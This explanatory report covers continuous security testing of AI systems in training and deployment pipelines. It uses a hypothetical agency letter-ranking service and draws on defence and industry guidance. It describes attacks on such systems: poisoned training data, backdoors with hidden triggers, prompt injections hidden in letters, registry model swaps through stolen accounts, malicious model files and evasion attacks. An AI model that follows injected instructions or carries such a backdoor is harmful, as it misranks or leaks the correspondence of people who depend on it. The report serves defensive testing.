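# Continuous Security Testing of AI Systems in Training and Deployment Pipelines

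## What the pipelines are and why one security test is not enough

Continuous security testing means checking and attacking an AI system every time it changes, and at intervals while people use it, instead of only once before launch. Most of the tests run inside the pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that turns data and code into a running AI system. The practice comes from software engineering, where many teams run security checks on every change to the code. AI systems need additional tests because new training data can change a model's behaviour even when the code stays the same.

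In a hypothetical example, a public agency buys a document-sorting service that ranks its incoming documents by urgency. The contractor that supplies it licenses a language model from a third party, fine-tunes it (trains it further on examples of the task) and runs the result on a commercial cloud. The contractor retrains the model and releases the new version every two weeks, or 26 times a year. The agency suffers if the service ranks an urgent letter last, but the contractor, the model's licensor and the cloud company run all the systems involved.

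### From data to a working model

MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the practice of automating the training, release and monitoring of models. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on MLOps pipelines and defences against them, traces the idea to 2015 and quotes an industry description of it as an "assembly line" for models.

The pipeline begins with data collection. Data may come from web pages, sensors or paid contributors; the document-sorting service uses past documents and the urgency that clerks assigned to them. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates, correcting errors and putting everything into one format. They save the dataset under a version number so they can later tell which data produced which model.

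In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers on the examples are close to correct. Engineers then evaluate the trained model by running it on documents that were not in the training data and counting its mistakes. If there are too many, they change the data or the settings and train again, so a team may build many models for each one it keeps.

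A candidate that performs well goes into the model registry, from which the team releases approved versions. Good records of data, code and settings let the team return to an earlier version if a new one performs poorly. The registry's contents are one kind of artefact, meaning anything a pipeline stores or passes on, such as a dataset, a model file, a software package or a container (a program bundled with whatever it needs to run). Artefacts matter for security because an intruder could alter or replace any of them between steps.

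Before deployment, according to *Towards Secure MLOps*, the team tests the model under conditions close to actual use and puts it through an approval process that combines automated measurements with human review. The automated part of such a process is a release gate, a check that a new version must pass before it can move on. Deployment then puts the approved version on the servers that handle real requests.

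Once the model is in use, monitoring software records how well it performs. Performance tends to decline as the inputs come to differ from the training data. For example, the agency might introduce a new form that the model ranks too low. Clerks correct the ranking, and the contractor adds their corrections to the dataset for the next fortnightly retraining. The last stage of the pipeline therefore supplies data to the first, so a person who can influence what the service receives this month may have some influence over how the model behaves next month.

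### Where the software pipeline joins

A model file does nothing until a program calls it. In the document-sorting service, a program extracts the text of each document, places it after a prompt (the standing instructions to the model), sends both to the model and files the document according to the model's answer. The program is conventional software with its own pipeline.

Software development in which security checks run automatically at every stage, from writing code to operating it, is usually called DevSecOps. The US Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025), written for the department's test teams, divides the work into ten phases with control gates between them: plan, develop, build, test, release, deliver, deploy, operate, monitor and feedback. Developers may decide whether a build is ready for testing, while the "product owner"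 decides on release and deployment. On some programmes, depending on the risk, senior officials make those later decisions instead. Much of the movement between gates is automated through continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). A change to the code triggers a new build and a round of tests, and a version that passes is ready to ship.

The two pipelines meet when the software pipeline takes a model version from the registry and packages it with the program, the prompt and outside libraries. They then move through the gates as one package. The pipelines meet again in operation, where the same monitoring can reveal a bug in the program or a weakness in the model.

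The connection between the pipelines is easy to get wrong. Retraining can produce a new model without any change to the code, so if only code changes trigger the security tests, a retrained model can reach the agency without those tests running. The contractor has to make sure that a new registry entry or a new prompt also triggers them.

### Why a passed test goes stale

The older practice is a single penetration test before launch. Specialists spend days or weeks trying to break into the finished system and report what they found, then the supplier makes repairs and the system goes live. This is reasonable when the system will change little after launch. For the document-sorting service, it would cover only the first of the year's 26 releases.

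The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science and engineering, examined the problem for the Air Force in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). In one chapter, *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (DAF is the Department of the Air Force), the committee noted that a model's performance could change significantly with every update. Retraining produces new weights, and an attack that failed against the old weights may work against the new ones. The committee therefore held that retraining calls for regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether anything has broken.

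More data from real use generally improves a model. But the committee warned that it can also make the model much worse if the data is corrupt or if an adversary has tampered with it to change the model's behaviour (data poisoning), and the damage is greatest when nobody notices the problem.

Other changes do not alter the weights. An engineer may reword the prompt or give the model a tool, such as one that looks up earlier letters from the same sender. Testers of the first version could measure how easily a hostile document could be marked urgent, but not what it might extract from a database the model was not yet connected to. Dependencies also change, because the owners of the outside libraries, the cloud services and the licensed model issue updates on their own schedules.

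Even a system that stays the same grows less secure as attackers learn. The National Academies committee found that defences against attacks on AI models are designed for known attacks and do not hold against new ones. A test passed last spring is therefore evidence only of security against the attacks known then.

How often a test result expires depends on which of these things has changed. The National Academies committee observed that most current AI models do not learn by themselves after deployment. Developers train, test and deploy them, then deliberately retrain them later. The document-sorting service's weights therefore change on 26 known dates a year, and each is a natural time to test. New attacks and other companies' updates have no set dates, so tests tied only to the release calendar will miss some important changes.

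The committee also found that existing research on attacks mostly assumes unimpeded access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to get with a deployed Air Force system behind the usual protections. This is less reassuring for the document-sorting service, because anyone who can write to the agency can put text in front of its model. The committee also thinks that some backdoors (hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input) may escape the best available tests until the trigger arrives. Running such a test 26 times instead of once would not help much against these backdoors.

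### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have argued for decades about when to test and who should do it, and most of the official guidance distinguishes developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing looks for faults during development so that they can be fixed. Operational testing is done independently, under realistic conditions, to judge whether a system is fit for service. *Test and Evaluation* (2024), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, links developmental testing to the engineering question of whether a system meets its requirements, and operational testing to the question of whether it does what its users need. American law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions with typical military users, and a separate Pentagon office has overseen it since 1983.

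A developmental test of the document-sorting service might check that a new release ranks a fixed set of documents correctly and resists a list of known tricks. In an operational test, independent testers would watch ordinary clerks use the service on a normal day's post while a red team sent in its own documents. A red team is a group of people authorised to attack a system as a real adversary would.

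The Air Force has traditionally separated developmental testing from operational testing. The National Academies chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the sequence for aircraft. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing; if it passes, it enters service. Development and testing end at a later milestone, sometimes years afterwards. A model updated every two weeks never reaches that milestone, because it is still in development while it is in service. The committee concluded that procedures with a clear line between the two phases had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fail when testers apply them to AI.

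### The call for continuous testing in defence

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged the armed services to make testing a continuous part of development, deployment and maintenance, and to monitor systems while they run. The National Academies committee built on that recommendation in its report, published on 7 September 2023. The committee had found no standard, repeatable process for testing AI in the Air Force, only procedures improvised for each project. It wanted a "radical shift" towards testing across a system's whole life, with independent red teams as a regular part of it. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) summarised the report as calling for immediate and sustained investment in testing, among other things.

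The committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that systems on which missions or lives depend should undergo a short operational test, in simulation if need be, before each substantive update enters service. It did not ask for every test to be repeated in full at every release. It expected the amount of testing to depend on the size of the change, with later versions usually needing less. It also had some evidence that testing can be fast. On Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, one developer's test system cut the time needed to evaluate suppliers' models from months to hours, using test data withheld from the suppliers. Those evaluations measured accuracy, mostly in recognising images, rather than resistance to attack.

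The Defense Science Board reached a similar position in August 2024 from a wider study of weapons testing. Its task force concluded that testing tied to a programme's milestones will not keep up with AI systems, and it set out three cases according to how fast a system must change:

- Software that recognises tanks and other large targets needs updating only occasionally, and human testers can check each version much as they do now.
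- Equipment for defeating roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, because the bomb-makers adapt. Here automated tests do the work and a tester reviews the overall results.
- Electronic-warfare systems may have to adapt faster than a person can react. Testers can only examine beforehand the limits placed on what goes in and what comes out.

The document-sorting service falls between the first and second cases in this scheme. Two weeks is enough time for a person to review the results of each release, but hardly enough for a team to design and run new tests by hand.

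The task force also looked at why the Pentagon was not already working this way. The Pentagon had a purchasing route for software that changes often, but the task force found no weapon programme using it. In the Air Force's air operations centre, a developer with both kinds of testing built into its process was producing new features much faster than the milestone reviews could clear them. The clash was clearest in security testing, where instructions for the software route called for continuous testing but another rule required the Air Force's 177th Information Warfare Aggressor Squadron to carry out the adversarial assessment. The task force saw no conflict in principle between automated scanning and human red teams, and wanted developers to quickly repair whatever either found.

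Both bodies relied largely on briefings and experience of past programmes, so their agreement is informed judgement, not a measurement of how many more weaknesses continuous testing finds. Their agreement has nonetheless shaped official guidance. The Department of Defense guidebook of January 2025 tells testers to replace separate test events with a continuum of testing and to automate much of the work. It also tells them to keep testing cyber security by hand in every phase, and refers them to another guidebook for instructions.

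## Deciding what to test and when to test again

A contractor that releases a new version every two weeks cannot run every known attack against each one. It must identify where an attacker could do the most damage, test there first, and decide in advance which later changes will require another test.

### What an attacker could change or steal

*Towards Secure MLOps* arranges attacks by the stage of the pipeline where they occur. Most researchers who study attacks on AI take one kind at a time, such as data poisoning, and try it on a model under controlled conditions. The paper takes its attacks largely from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, and adds examples from red-team exercises and real break-ins. Arranging attacks by stage suits a test plan because the stages share accounts, storage and computers, so an intruder who gets into one stage may be able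 to reach the next.

An attacker who gains access to the training data can poison it. In the document-sorting service, outsiders have a limited way to do this through the clerks' corrections. An intruder in the storage system could do much more by changing the urgency labels directly. The dataset is also worth stealing because it consists of other people's letters.

The pipeline's dependencies include outside libraries, the licensed model and notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code). An attacker who tampers with one of them may be able to run code inside the pipeline with an engineer's permissions. The survey gives the example of malicious code in notebooks shared on Colab, Google's service for running them. Security scanners also belong on the map because they have access to the pipeline.

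Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, can give access to several stages of a pipeline at once. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of X-Force Red, IBM's team of professional attackers, studied what an attacker could do with a stolen valid credential. They examined three commercial platforms for training and releasing models: Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. Between them, their attacks poisoned training data and copied datasets and trained models. The attacks needed no flaw in the platforms, because an authorised user is allowed to do all of these things. Attackers commonly find credentials on shared drives, internal websites and employees' computers, or trick people into handing them over.

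A test that only sends letters to the model would miss this weakness, so testers also have to check what each account can do and whether anyone would notice its misuse. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. Their work shows what an attacker can do with a stolen account, but not how often accounts are stolen. The survey does describe some real cases, including the ShadowRay attacks of 2023, in which weak authentication let intruders take over computing power and copy data. At Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, one misconfiguration exposed credentials that gave access to its private code.

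Model files can be dangerous because some formats carry code that runs when a computer loads the file. Hawkins and Thompson point to an attack on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in which someone altered more than 100 models so that loading one gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The model registry is also a risk, because anyone who can write to it may be able to swap an approved version for another after testing, and anyone who can read it can copy the model and look for weaknesses in private.

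An attacker can reach the deployed interface without breaking into anything. A letter to the agency might contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a language model's input that the model follows against its operator's wishes. The writer might also choose words that the model wrongly treats as signs of urgency. Researchers have also copied models on BigML by sending many queries and studying the answers. Copying the agency's model this way would be hard for someone who writes to the agency and never sees the ranking, but easier for someone with a clerk's account.

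### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, requires this kind of planning for its own systems. Its Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect on 25 February 2026. The manual covers systems that the department develops or buys, including commercial services, and older systems when they change.

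Under the manual, each programme sets up a cyber working group to plan the tests. The testers must be independent of the developers, and they may not leave out a component because they expect it to fail. Testing must come before every authorisation decision, in which an official accepts the risk of running the system. The government must at least observe all of the contractor's security tests.

Version 3 of the *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, published in June 2025, gives advice on what to test and when to test again. Standard (2025), in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, introduced it to test teams on behalf of the Pentagon's developmental test office. The new version replaces the older six-phase process with a cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, which programmes repeat for as long as the system lasts. Standard also announced an Appendix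 M on AI-enabled systems, which the office planned to put online separately in August 2025.

The manual has little on AI. It lists poisoning of the training data and model parameters, tampering with analytics, and theft of the model for working groups to consider. It describes 26 types of test, from penetration testing to bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses), but none is specific to machine learning, so a programme that buys an AI system has to work out much of the AI testing for itself.

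### The six scoping activities

The planning stage of the loop contains six recurring activities that the Department of War's manual *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists for test teams. The manual does not bind civilian agencies, but the agency buying the document-sorting service could use the same six activities.

The working group first checks that testers can measure each requirement. "The service must resist manipulation" fails this check. Standard gives the example of an invented emergency vehicle dispatch system that must keep working after an attacker compromises part of it. She makes this measurable by requiring the equipment to switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds of detecting the compromise and to keep reporting each vehicle's location with a delay of no more than 10 seconds. The agency could set a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve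 their aim) for letters written to raise their own rank. It could also require the service to switch to sorting by date within ten minutes if the model fails.

The next step is the threat assessment. Military programmes can ask intelligence staff who might attack them and how, but the agency has to rely on public sources such as ATLAS and on what it knows about the people who write to it. One likely attacker is a person who wants their own letter read first and can attack the system by posting a letter. A company that wants complaints about it to go unread has a harder task, because it would have to poison the training data or flood the service with letters that look more urgent. A criminal who wants personal details from the letters would probably look for a stolen account.

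The attack surface is everything through which an attacker could get in or cause harm. For the document-sorting service, most of it lies in the stages described above. The manual adds the development pipeline, which testers should examine before it produces any code if they can. Standard's example gives each entry point two scores from 1 to 5, the first for the feasibility of an attack and the second for the capability of the adversary. A USB port that engineers had disabled and filled with epoxy scored 1 and 4, while the suppliers' update system scored 5 and 5. The agency might give incoming letters 5 for feasibility and 3 for capability, because anyone can send one but few senders know how to attack a language model. These scores are judgements, but they give the group a written reason for testing one entry point before another.

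In the criticality analysis, the group identifies the parts the mission depends on. A fault in the model, the prompt or the program that files the letters could directly put an urgent letter at the bottom of the pile. A fault in the dataset of corrections could do the same two weeks later, through the next model. A page of weekly statistics matters much less. Following the manual, the group then goes back and revises the attack surface, because a dataset like the corrections may look like a harmless office record until someone traces where it goes.

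The group also collects earlier test results, including results from similar systems and from tests unrelated to security. A sudden loss of accuracy on one kind of letter, for example, could be an early sign of poisoning. Before the first release, the agency will have no results of its own, so it could ask the contractor for results from versions built for other customers.

The last activity, the mission-based cyber risk assessment, brings the other five together. One way to do it is a table-top exercise. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* describes this as a discussion run like a wargame, followed by an analysis of how each weakness could threaten the mission. The manual requires people who think like attackers to work through it with defenders, operators and design engineers.

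For the document-sorting service, a clerk, a contractor's engineer, a cloud specialist and a red-team member might spend a day on it. Suppose the red-team member proposes stealing an engineer's account and replacing the model in the registry with one that ranks every complaint about a certain company last. The engineer thinks the registry would accept the file. The clerk thinks nobody would notice for weeks, because the people who complained would assume that the agency was slow. The group rates the risk as high and writes down three tests:

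- whether one engineer's account can change the registry without a second person's approval
- whether the release gate rejects a model file that the pipeline did not produce
- whether monitoring picks up a run of low rankings for letters about one company.

The exercise depends heavily on who takes part, and it will miss any attack that none of them thinks of. The manual allows for this by stating that the assessment should inform later testing without limiting it. The agency should therefore leave its red team some time to explore.

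### A test schedule

In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) join others in calling for the Pentagon to test AI continuously. Such testing still needs dates, but the manual does not set any for software that changes often. After releasing its first usable version, a programme sets its own pace. The schedule below is therefore only one reasonable option for the document-sorting service.

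| When | What to test | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to the code, prompt or settings | Known weaknesses in the code and outside libraries; credentials left in files; a short set of hostile letters | The contractor's pipeline, within minutes |
| Every retraining (26 times a year) | All of the above; signs of tampering in the new data; hidden code in the model file; the full set of known attacks, compared with the last release | The contractor's pipeline, overnight; a person reviews the results |
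| Every quarter | New attacks on the running service; what each account can reach; whether staff notice an intrusion and can restore an earlier version | An independent red team, with the clerks and engineers |
| After a trigger | Whatever the change affects, and the full set of known attacks | The pipeline first, then the red team if the change is large |

Engineers may change the code several times a day, so the tests in the first row have to be quick. They still include some hostile letters, in case a new prompt has weakened the service. The quarterly tests cover problems that can arise without a release, such as an account that still works after its owner has moved to another job. The working group should also repeat the six scoping activities every quarter and add any new attacks to the automated set.

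### What counts as a trigger

The manual lists 11 kinds of change after which a programme should reassess its risks. They include new releases, new components, newly found vulnerabilities, new methods of attack and changes among suppliers. Retraining and incidents do not appear by name, although a programme could fit both under other headings. A busy team can easily persuade itself that a change is too small to count, so it should write down its definitions before the first release. For the document-sorting service, they might be:

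- **New data source:** Training examples come from somewhere that did not contribute to the last tested version, such as a web form or another agency's archive. Another two weeks of letters through the same channels does not count, because the retraining tests cover it. Testers check who can put material into the new source.
- **New base model:** The licensor supplies a different version, even if the name stays the same. The contractor's fine-tuning then starts from different weights, so the contractor repeats all the tests before release, including the quarterly ones.
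- **New tool or permission:** The service can read, change or send something that it could not before. If it can now look up earlier letters, testers try to make a hostile letter extract another person's correspondence.
- **New published attack:** Someone publishes a method or a vulnerability that could work against the service with the access that a real attacker would have. A named person decides within, say, three working days whether it applies. If it does, the team tests the version in use without waiting for the next release.
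- **Incident:** Someone breaks into the service, the pipeline or a supplier's systems, or comes close. After the repair, testers check that it works and that it has not opened another weakness, as the manual requires. If the intruder could write to the dataset or the registry, they also retest every version produced since the break-in began.

The manual's list also includes changes to the mission, which are easy to overlook because they may involve no technical change. For example, the agency might start using the rankings to decide which benefit appeals to hear first. The software would be the same, but people would have a much stronger reason to attack it.

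### For and against fixed intervals

The agency needs to test every quarter even when no trigger has fired, because triggers depend on someone noticing each change and reporting it. A licensor may update its model without telling anyone, and an attacker may steal a password without the agency finding out.

Engineers may also misjudge which changes matter. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cyber security, warn that small and sometimes undetectable changes in an AI system's inputs can alter its outputs, and that testers cannot fully predict those outputs. Skipping a test because a change looks minor is therefore risky. Fixed dates also have a practical advantage. The manual warns programmes to plan for test teams being scarce and in high demand, and an agency can book a red team in advance more easily than it can find one right after an incident.

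The main objection to testing at fixed intervals is the delay in finding weaknesses. If a weakness is equally likely to appear on any day and only a quarterly test can find it, it will go undetected for six and a half weeks on average and 13 at worst. The contractor may release six or seven versions in the 13 weeks between tests. A team may also test a system that has hardly changed because a test is due, then have no testers available when the base model changes a month later.

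The Pentagon has moved away from fixed phases for similar reasons. Standard argues that every system is unique and that standard recipes do not work. But a programme that sets its own testing schedule may test less often when it is behind on deliveries. The rule that testing must precede every authorisation decision limits this, though only weakly if an authorisation lasts for years.

The agency can combine the two by testing at least every 13 weeks, and sooner if a trigger occurs. If a new base model leads to a full red-team attack in week five, the next one is due 13 weeks after that. The manual has no measurements for working out the right maximum interval, so the agency has to adjust it from experience. It should shorten the interval if the quarterly tests keep finding serious weaknesses that the automated tests missed. It could lengthen the interval after several quarterly tests find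 nothing, as long as the red team was still trying new attacks.

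## Automated tests from training data to release

The contractor's pipeline has to run most of the scheduled tests automatically, so it needs a program that selects the tests for each stage, runs them, stores the results and stops the release if one fails. *CTML* (Ahmed, 2026) describes such a program, called Continuous Testing for Machine Learning. It consists of a registry of test definitions, a runner, a store of past results and connectors to common pipeline software. Both new code and retraining trigger it. If a test crashes, the program reports an error for the whole set, so nobody can mistake the crash for a pass.

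The tests come from many separate tools. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 white paper from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists free tools for each stage. The table gives some of them in the order the document-sorting service would need them.

| What the pipeline tests | Some of the tools that OpenSSF lists |
|---|---|
| Training data | Great Expectations and Deequ (rules for data), DVC (dataset versions), Evidently and whylogs (changes over time) |
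| Code, libraries and containers | Bandit (flaws in Python code), NB Defense (notebooks), Dependency-Check and Grype (known vulnerabilities) |
| Model files | ModelScan (hidden code) |
| Origin of artefacts | Sigstore (signatures), SLSA (build records), GUAC (links between artefacts) |
| Candidate model | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and TextAttack (altered inputs), Garak (attacks on language models) |
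| Assembled application | AFL++ (malformed inputs), Giskard (tests of models and the applications around them) |

OpenSSF offers these as examples and does not claim they are the best available. It also found that several of the general security tools on its list help little with model weights, the origin of training data or resistance to attack. Coverage is therefore weakest for the parts that AI adds to ordinary software.

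### Checks on the training data

At each retraining, the pipeline takes in new letters, their urgency labels and a record of where they came from. A provenance check compares each file with the list of approved sources and recalculates its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The check then lists files with no recorded source or the wrong hash. For example, it might flag a file of 300 labels that changed between the clerks' system and the training storage. It misses harmful content from approved sources, such as a hostile letter that arrives in the ordinary post.

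Anomaly checks examine the data. The simplest are rules about missing values, permitted ranges and duplicates. Others test for drift, which is a difference between new data and the model's training data. Ahmed tried both kinds on 10,000 synthetic readings from industrial machines. Ahmed removed about 10% of the values from two columns, and the dataset failed a check that allowed 5% to be missing. In another copy, Ahmed raised the average temperature by 10°C and shifted the readings of a second sensor. The drift test flagged both changes and did not flag pressure or vibration.

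That test was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each set that lies below that value. The result is the largest gap between the two shares, which was 0.847 for the altered temperatures and 0.042 for the pressure readings.

A small number of poisoned examples produces a much smaller gap. If the contractor retrains on 20,000 letters and an attacker wrote 100 of them (0.5%), those 100 can change the share of letters below any given value by at most 0.005, even if they are completely unlike the others. With two sets of 20,000 letters, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5% significance level only if the gap is at least about 0.014. Checking labels by hand has a similar limit, because a random sample of 200 letters would contain only one of the attacker's letters on average.

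*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into MLOps, recommends keeping a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples equal to at least 10% of the training data. This helps when an attacker works slowly. If the contractor compares each batch only with the previous one, each change may look small, but comparing them all with a fixed clean set shows the total change, though it would still miss the 100 letters.

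### Scans of code, credentials and containers

Every change to the code goes through scans that most software teams already use. Static analysis searches the source code, without running it, for dangerous patterns, such as a system command that includes text from an outsider, and reports the file and line number of each suspected flaw. It produces false alarms, and it cannot check whether the code does what the agency wants.

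A secret scanner looks for strings that resemble passwords, keys or access tokens. It should search notebooks and their saved output as well as ordinary code, because engineers often paste a key into a notebook for a quick test. It should also search earlier versions of each file, since deleting a key from the latest version leaves it in the history. When the scanner finds a key, the contractor has to cancel the key itself, because someone may already have copied it. The scanner can miss passwords that look like ordinary words, and it cannot find credentials that engineers keep outside the files it searches.

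Dependency scanners compare the names and versions of outside libraries with public databases of vulnerabilities. Container scanners do the same for everything packaged with the program, and many also check for unsafe settings, such as running with administrator rights. For the document-sorting service, a typical failure would be a published flaw in the library that extracts text from PDF letters. The scanner would list the installed version and any version that fixes the flaw.

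A malicious library that nobody has reported will pass a scan for known problems. OpenSSF advises teams to guard at least against typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package whose name is a likely misspelling of a popular one. Its Scorecard tool checks how well maintainers look after a project's code, for example whether someone reviews changes and how often they update the project's dependencies. These checks give some further warning but cannot prove that the code is safe.

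New vulnerabilities also appear after a release has passed its tests, so the contractor should keep a software bill of materials, a list of every component in the package, and compare it with the vulnerability databases every day. The two main formats for these lists are CycloneDX and SPDX. OpenSSF notes that CycloneDX does not yet cover key parts of machine-learning pipelines, while the latest version of SPDX can record information about AI.

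### Scans of model files

Model files need a separate scan for code that runs when they are loaded. Many contain pickle data, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer.

A scanner reads the instructions in a model file without carrying them out. It checks the functions that the file would call against a list of dangerous ones. A call to a function that runs operating-system commands is a clear failure, because loading weights does not require it. The scanner reports the function and the part of the file that calls it.

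Such a scanner can miss a dangerous function that is not on its list. An attacker may also damage or compress a file so that the scanner cannot read it but the loading program can. The release gate should therefore treat an unreadable file as a failure. A stricter scanner permits only functions that model files are known to need, but it raises more false alarms.

Safer file formats remove most of this problem. The best known, safetensors, stores the weights as plain numbers after a header that gives their names, types and dimensions. It has no place for instructions, so loading the file only reads data. If the licensor supplies a pickle file, the contractor can convert it on an isolated computer and let the registry accept only the converted version. The contractor still has to scan any Python code that comes with the weights, because some models need custom code to run. Neither the format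 nor the scan shows how the model behaves, so a backdoored model saved as safetensors passes both checks.

### Signatures and provenance records

These test results no longer apply if someone replaces the model afterwards. In the table-top exercise described earlier, the red-team member proposed replacing it in the registry. Signing the model is the main defence against this. The pipeline calculates the model's hash and signs it with a private key. Before loading the file, the server recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so the check fails and the server refuses the file.

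Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, provides tools for signing models. OpenSSF stresses that signing works only if someone verifies that the signature comes from an appropriate source. A server that accepts any valid signature would load a malicious model signed with an intruder's key. The document-sorting service should accept only signatures from its release pipeline, so that an engineer's stolen account is not enough to approve a model.

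The signature should cover the whole package, including the prompt, the program, the settings and the container. Otherwise an intruder could change the prompt without touching the tested model. The pipeline can list the hash of every part in one file and sign that file. If each test report includes the hashes of what it tested, the release gate can confirm that the reports match the package.

A provenance record adds an artefact's history. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording where and how a build took place. Zhang and colleagues would require a signed record of every model's dataset versions, training settings and training computers, as well as approval of each new version by both a data scientist and a security engineer. GUAC, another tool on OpenSSF's list, connects such records. If the contractor learns that last month's corrections contained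 poisoned labels, it can find every model trained on them.

A signature shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since. If an attacker poisoned the data before training, the pipeline will sign the poisoned model as usual, and an attacker who controls the pipeline can have anything signed. Where a supplier offers a model only through an online interface, customers have no weights file to check and have to rely on the supplier to announce changes.

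### Attacks on the candidate model

After training produces a candidate model, the pipeline runs an attack suite against it. The suite consists of known attacks, a program that runs them, and a rule for deciding whether each one succeeded. It outputs the success rate for each type of attack and the inputs that worked. Engineers need those inputs to repair the model and to repeat the attacks on later versions.

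Evasion attacks change an input so that the model gets it wrong. With access to the weights, a program can calculate which changes will increase the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack on image models, does this in one step:

*altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)*

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so attacks on text usually swap synonyms or alter spellings. For the document-sorting service, the suite could reword routine letters and count how many the service moves to the top of the pile. Someone has to read a sample of these letters, because the rewording may have made some of them urgent, and those don't count as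 successful attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested evasion and poisoning attacks on a system that detects pedestrians in street photographs. They used the public CityPersons dataset, which has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. They trained one version normally and another with four defences: mixing patches of different training images, stopping training early, including attacked images in the training (adversarial training), and transferring what one model had learned to another. The table shows the share of reasonably large and visible pedestrians missed, averaged over nine limits on false alarms.

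| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning, with a 10% chance of moving each training label | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that works | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped a great deal under attack but made the system slightly worse otherwise, and they raised the average time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Training against stronger attacks reduced performance without attacks much more. In a separate comparison without attacks, one such setting gave a miss rate of 23.65% after 450 passes through the training data, compared with 11.3% after 290 passes with no defence. Adversarial training with early stopping sometimes did as well as all four defences together, or better, so a contractor may not need all of them.

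Zhang and colleagues partly credit continuous monitoring for the good results, but their experiment only compared ways of training a model on a fixed benchmark. They did not test a live pipeline or a language model. Their figures are good evidence that known defences work against known attacks on this detector, but weak evidence of how the document-sorting service would perform.

CTML provides even less evidence about attacks. Ahmed's framework includes adversarial testing as one of its robustness tests, but the case study only added random noise to the inputs of a model that predicts machine failures. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 reduced accuracy from 92% to 82%, below the required 85%. Random noise is a much easier test than an attack, because most random changes do little harm and an attacker looks for the harmful ones. The case study's other results concern data quality, drift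 and speed, so a system could pass every test in the case study without facing an attack.

To test for prompt injection, the suite adds instructions to ordinary letters, perhaps in white text, in an attachment or in another language. Each attack should have an aim that a program can check, such as getting a routine letter into the ten most urgent. Where the aim is harder to define, teams often use a second language model to judge the results and need to check a sample of its decisions. If the model's answers vary, the suite should send each letter several times. The main weakness of these tests is that the attacks are known. A model that has learned to ignore the phrases in the suite may still follow the same instruction in new words, so a low attack success rate does not mean that a determined attacker would fail.

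Data-extraction tests try to make the model reveal its training data. Before training, the contractor can add invented details, such as a false name with a false case number. After training, the suite gives the model the name, checks whether it supplies the number, and counts how many invented details it reveals. The test may miss real details that appear more often in the training data than the invented ones, or that come out only in response to a different question. The suite should also query the language model directly, because the finished service shows only rankings and could hide a leak that a later version would expose.

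### When one defence weakens another

A failed attack test usually leads the contractor to add a defence, which may affect the defences already in place. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing defences separately and in combination. The researchers began with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, and only 14 both ran and gave consistent results. The researchers included 11 defences in the system and tested about 700 combinations on a small image-recognition model, using the standard CIFAR-10 image set.

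Whether two defences worked well together often depended on when the researchers applied them. Removing suspicious examples before training and then using adversarial training improved resistance to both poisoning and evasion, but trying to remove the effects of poisoning after training conflicted with adversarial training. Order could also matter within a stage. When the model had certain later defences as well, removing suspicious examples before adding a watermark (a hidden mark of ownership) generally gave better results than removing them afterwards.

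Defences applied before or during training changed the measured performance of other defences in more than 95% of combinations. For 13 of the 15 pairs that other researchers had already examined, Sharma and colleagues agreed with at least one earlier finding. They kept the training settings that came with each defence, so some conflicts may be due to incompatible settings and could disappear with adjustment. The results also come from one small model, but they are still a good reason for the contractor to rerun the whole attack suite after adding a defence, including attacks that the defence is not meant to stop.

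### Why a poisoned model can pass

The poisoned labels in the pedestrian experiment more than doubled the miss rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught them. A model with a backdoor would pass that test, because the test letters don't contain the trigger and the model ranks them correctly. The tester could try to guess the trigger, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Trying them all would take about four years at a million attempts a second.

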